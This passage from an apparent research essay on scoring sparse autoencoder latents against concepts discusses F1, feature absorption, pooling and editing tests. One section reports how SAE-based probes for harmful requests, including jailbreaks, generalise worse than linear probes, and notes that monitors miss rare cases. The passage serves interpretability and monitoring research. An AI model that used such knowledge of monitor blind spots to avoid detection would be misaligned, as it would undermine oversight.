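The assumption about false positives is generous. Zhang and colleagues found that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fired did not start with the relevant letter. Many of these latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem", and one for the fragment "st" also fires on "estanding". If each of the 45 latents fires on four words that do not start with S as well as on its four S-words, precision falls to 0.79 and F1 to 0.83, and most of the gain disappears.

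F1 is also lenient about which latents to add. If a latent adds $a$ correct firings and $b$ false ones, a little algebra shows that F1 rises whenever

$$\frac{a}{a+b} > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

If F1 is 0.80, adding a latent raises it when more than 40% of the new firings are correct. Someone who searches a large dictionary for latents that raise F1 can therefore accept many whose new firings are mostly wrong.

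### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues replace the single score with three standards. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and compare it with a unit, the set of inputs on which every latent in a chosen group fires.

- A unit detects a concept if it includes the whole concept, apart from cases with zero probability. It may also include other inputs.
- It separates the concept if it also excludes every other input in the data. The error is the probability of an input on which unit and concept disagree.
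- It approximates the concept if the two also agree closely across the whole space of activation vectors, including regions that contain no data. This requires a second probability distribution to say how much those regions matter.

The main latent in the example does not detect "starts with S", because it misses 300 words. Adding the absorbing latents can't help, since a unit fires only when all its latents fire together, and each added latent can only shrink the set of words it fires on. This framework does not allow the kind of pooling that Karvonen and colleagues use.

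For separation, the latent and the concept disagree on 350 of the 100,000 words in the test set, an error of 0.0035. This small error is weak evidence of a good match, because a latent that never fires would have an error of only 0.01. Dividing the number of disagreements by the number of words in the concept is more useful, and gives 0.35 for the main latent and 1 for the silent one. This adjustment isn't in the paper. Approximation can't be scored from these counts, because it depends on activations outside the test set.

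Requiring latents to fire together improves precision, much as pooling them improves recall. On a set of photographs with ten classes, the best single latent for tench (a fish) in one SAE had an F1 of 0.446, while predicting tench only when five latents all fired had an F1 of 0.768. A rule that considers only single latents can therefore miss a concept that several broad latents identify together.

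Zhang and colleagues relaxed the detection requirement for first letters. For each letter, they chose the latent that fired on the fewest tokens while still covering 70% of the words with that letter. The main latent in the example would only just meet this threshold. Across 36 SAEs, the chosen latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most were too broad, and one for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". They conclude that the SAE learns a nearby concept, roughly "the letter near the start". In that case, some of the main latent's 50 false positives might be correct firings for a concept that isn't on the list.

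### The same rules on coloured shapes

Composed latents score differently under these rules. The table gives the scores for the invented S latent and the concept "blue" in the dictionary of nine equally common coloured shapes.

| Rule | "Starts with S" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 above 0.4 | pass | pass |
| F1 above 0.8 | fail | fail |
| Best single F1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Pooling of latents with precision of at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
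| Main latent or latents with any absorbing ones | 0.91, from 46 latents | 1.00, from 3 latents |
| Detection | no | no |
| Separation error, relative to the concept's size | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The S latent does better when only one latent counts, and "blue" does better when several can contribute. All three blue latents qualify as main latents under the 0.03 rule for splits, but each is also used for a shape. A score of 1.00 for all six concepts would therefore be accurate about what someone can read off the dictionary but misleading about what each latent represents.

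Makelov and colleagues also add combinations and unions of the original properties to the list of concepts they consider when looking for the best interpretation of a latent. A "blue square" latent would then be a perfect match for "blue and square" instead of half a match for "blue". This is reasonable when the aim is to describe the latent, but it doesn't show whether the dictionary contains "blue".

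### Should a different decomposition get credit?

Makelov and colleagues argue that a dictionary can be useful without containing the latents a researcher expected. They therefore test whether someone can use its latents to control the language model, regardless of what each latent represents.

Makelov and colleagues use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". They describe each sentence by three properties: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. This list is less arbitrary than most, since earlier research had found that GPT-2 Small uses these properties to solve the task. For each value of each property, they compute a reference vector, which is the average activation for sentences with that value minus the overall average. Replacing the vector for "Mary" as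 the next name with the vector for another name should change only that property.

For an SAE, they search for a small number of latents to remove or add so that the activation comes as close as possible to that of the altered sentence. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does with the altered sentence's real activation. With only two latents changed, basic SAEs did markedly worse than the reference vectors, but two newer designs (gated and TopK) were competitive. They came closest when the search could use any active latent, rather than only those with the best F1 for the property, so a latent can be useful without a high F1. However, these SAEs were trained on sentences from the task itself, and basic SAEs trained on ordinary text did even worse than the basic SAEs trained on task sentences.

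This test needs a safeguard against composed latents. If a dictionary had one latent for every combination of names and positions, swapping one latent would replace the whole representation, and the edit would succeed without showing that the properties are separate. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes. The share from latent $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b})}{\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b}\|_2^2}$$

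where $z_i$ is its activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction and $\mathbf{b}$ the decoder offset. The shares of all active latents add up to 1.

Turning a blue square red with separate latents means removing "blue", whose share is 0.5 if the colour and shape are equally strong and at right angles. With composed latents, it means removing "blue square", whose share is 1, and adding "red square". Both edits give the right result, but the second removes a larger share because it also takes out the shape and puts it back. When the goal is control, scoring latents this way is better than using F1, because it gives credit to a different decomposition without treating all decompositions as equal.

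The researcher still has some influence. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties, and that finding suitable ones takes a lot of work for each new task.

### When pooling measures the search

Pooling uses labels to choose the latents, so a high score may reflect that choice more than the dictionary itself. In the extreme case of a dictionary with one latent for every word, pooling the latents for all S-words would give a perfect score for "starts with S", even if no latent carried information about spelling. Pooling the latents for a random list of words would also give a perfect score for that list.

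Several controls can limit this problem. Karvonen and colleagues select latents on one set of games and score them on another. Their SAEs for random models scored only 0.01 on board reconstruction for chess and 0.08 for Othello, so pooling alone evidently can't produce a high score from just any dictionary. Makelov and colleagues repeated their edits with an SAE whose decoder directions were frozen at their random starting values, and it did significantly worse.

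A separate test set can still overstate recall on new words if it shares words with the first set, because the "short" latent will work equally well in both. If a researcher instead splits the words into two halves, finds absorbing latents on one half and tests on the other, recall would stay at about 0.70, because those latents respond to particular words and would mostly not activate on new ones. The 0.88 therefore applies to words already checked and gives no reason to expect the same recall on others.

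Three precautions seem sensible, though they are inferences rather than tests from the papers. Whole kinds of example, such as words or types of request, should be held out when selecting latents. The same search should also be run on random sets of the same size, to show how much of the score comes from searching. Finally, an absorbing latent should get credit only if an ablation test shows that it carries the concept and doesn't just fire on the right word.

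### Monitoring needs recall on rare cases

A monitor has to recognise a known concept whenever it occurs, including in unusual forms. In the example, average recall is 0.70 even though recall is zero on 45 words. Similarly, a monitor for harmful requests could have good average recall but miss requests involving malware.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of how well SAE latents detect harmful intent, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Harmful requests came from one collection and harmless ones from another, and some included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get past a model's refusals. A second test set used other collections and unseen jailbreaks. It also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as a harmful text followed by a request to repeat it in capitals.

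A linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was above 0.999. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fitted them and did well on new requests of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the probe on full activations.

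Pooled credit can be misleading if the latents are scored only on familiar requests. The 20 latents together would have seemed to capture harmful intent on those requests, but on unfamiliar requests they captured it less well than the probe did.

Some of the information was missing from the dictionaries. Smith and colleagues found that a full linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower for an SAE with the extra chat training. On the training examples, the gap was only about 0.001. Pooling more latents can't recover information the reconstruction has lost, just as it can't recover the 60 lost words in the example.

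Smith and colleagues list absorption among the flaws of SAEs, but they did not measure it in this test, so how much it contributed is unknown. They suggest several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAEs may lack some of the directions needed to represent it, or the sparse probes may have relied on latents that track misleading cues.

Sam Marks, a co-author of the board-game study, argued that the experiment doesn't test whether an SAE's concepts are clear or complete, because even a perfect decomposition might not make sparse probes generalise better than ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind work, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap implies a failure to find the right concepts. Another participant suggested that the SAE might have found a concept slightly different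 from the benchmark's definition of harm. The latent would then deserve little credit for matching the label but could still describe the model accurately.

Marks's objection is a good reason not to judge SAEs in general by this result. It matters less to someone who has to choose a monitor, because the linear probe was better whatever the reason. Results on other tasks are similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE-based classifiers with simpler methods on 113 tasks. The team's own summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat those methods in difficult conditions.

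Credit for absorbing latents therefore matters little for monitoring, because finding them requires labels, and anyone with labels can train a probe. In the example, the probe detects 940 words, while the 46 pooled latents detect 880.

### Discovery can accept a fragment

Gaps in a match matter much less when the aim is to find a concept that nobody had thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this difference in aims explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. The main negative results come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detecting it or steering a model towards it, while the positive results come from tasks where the aim is to discover the concept.

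One of their examples is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on vector representations of the headlines, pick out latents that predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. They can then label the headlines directly for the described concept and check whether the concept predicts clicks. This check doesn't use the latent, so it doesn't matter if the latent failed to activate on some headlines that contain the concept.

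A latent that misses 30% of a concept's cases can still reveal nearly all of the concept's effect. Suppose that headlines with the concept have a click rate of 10% and all others 5%, and that the latent has the same 700 correct firings and 50 false ones. If its misses are unrelated to clicks, the headlines on which it fires have a click rate of about 9.7%. In a collection of 100,000 headlines, the rate for those on which it doesn't fire stays very close to 5%.

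For discovery, precision is more valuable than recall. Peng and colleagues describe a language model that ends a line of verse with "grab it" and the next with "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. If that latent had fired for all animals, the evidence would have been much weaker. A composed latent could mislead by being too specific, suggesting that blue squares matter when the cause is the color blue.

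Smith and colleagues also had some success of this kind. One of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. A probe might have learned to rely on this difference. The latent could expose it without firing on every question, so a partial match can be enough to find such a problem. But an SAE may not be necessary, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could uncover these problems about as well.

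Checking a hypothesis afterwards can rule out false leads, but it can't recover a concept that never appeared among the candidates. If a researcher examines which latents fire and reports that the model was not thinking about deception, that claim depends on recall, just as a monitor does. When latents are used for discovery, a partial match should get credit for the concepts it helps find, but not for conclusions that a concept is absent because the latent didn't fire.

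Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important case, and that SAEs may still be useful there. Their distinction is more about what a search is for than how good the dictionary is, so the same latent can deserve nearly full credit in one study and very little in another.

### Editing needs every carrier

Removing a concept from a model's activations requires finding everything that carries it. In the example, the information is known to be present for 940 words. Switching off the main latent affects 700 of them, or 74%. Switching off the absorbing latents too raises this to 94%. For the other 6%, the information is in the reconstruction error, which changes to the latents can't affect if the researcher adds the error back. Partial absorption could make removal even less complete, because other latents may carry some of the direction even where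 the main latent fires. This fits the uneven results Chanin and colleagues got when they edited first letters.

The absorbing latents are also poorly suited to removing only spelling information. Most of the "short" latent's direction represents things other than spelling, so switching it off removes much of what the SAE represents about the word. A researcher could remove only the part along the probe direction, but this relies on the probe to isolate the spelling information, and the researcher could use the probe the same way on the original activations without an SAE.

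Adding a concept is easier in principle because it takes only one clean decoder direction, and in the toy experiments absorption left the main latent's decoder intact. A dictionary might therefore deserve high credit for adding "starts with S" and much lower credit for removing it. This is an inference from the mechanism. Still, in a comparison by Wu and colleagues, summarised by Peng and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning were both better at making a model mention a given concept than strengthening the SAE latent that best predicted it.

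### What to report beside the headline figure

Karvonen and colleagues set a useful precedent by reporting a single-latent score and a pooled score together, and comparing each with a random baseline and a linear probe. The other studies' results suggest some additions, but the list is an inference and no single paper proposes it.

- Precision and recall for each concept, with the cut-off and the frequency of the concept in the test set. F1 alone can't distinguish a latent with gaps from one that fires too often.
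- Recall for each known kind of example, or at least for the worst one. This matters most for monitoring.
- A breakdown of the misses into those that other latents absorb, those lost in the reconstruction error and those that the probe misses too.
- The pooled score as a separate figure, with the number of latents, the method of finding them, and the result on kinds of example left out of the search.
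- The number of concepts that share each latent, so that readers can recognise a dictionary of combinations.

The entry for the invented latent might read, "One latent matches 'starts with S' with F1 0.80, precision 0.93 and recall 0.70 (0.74 against the probe). Its recall is zero on 45 known words. Adding 45 latents found with labels raises recall to 0.88 on the words searched. No latent carries the first letter of another 60 words that the probe recognises."
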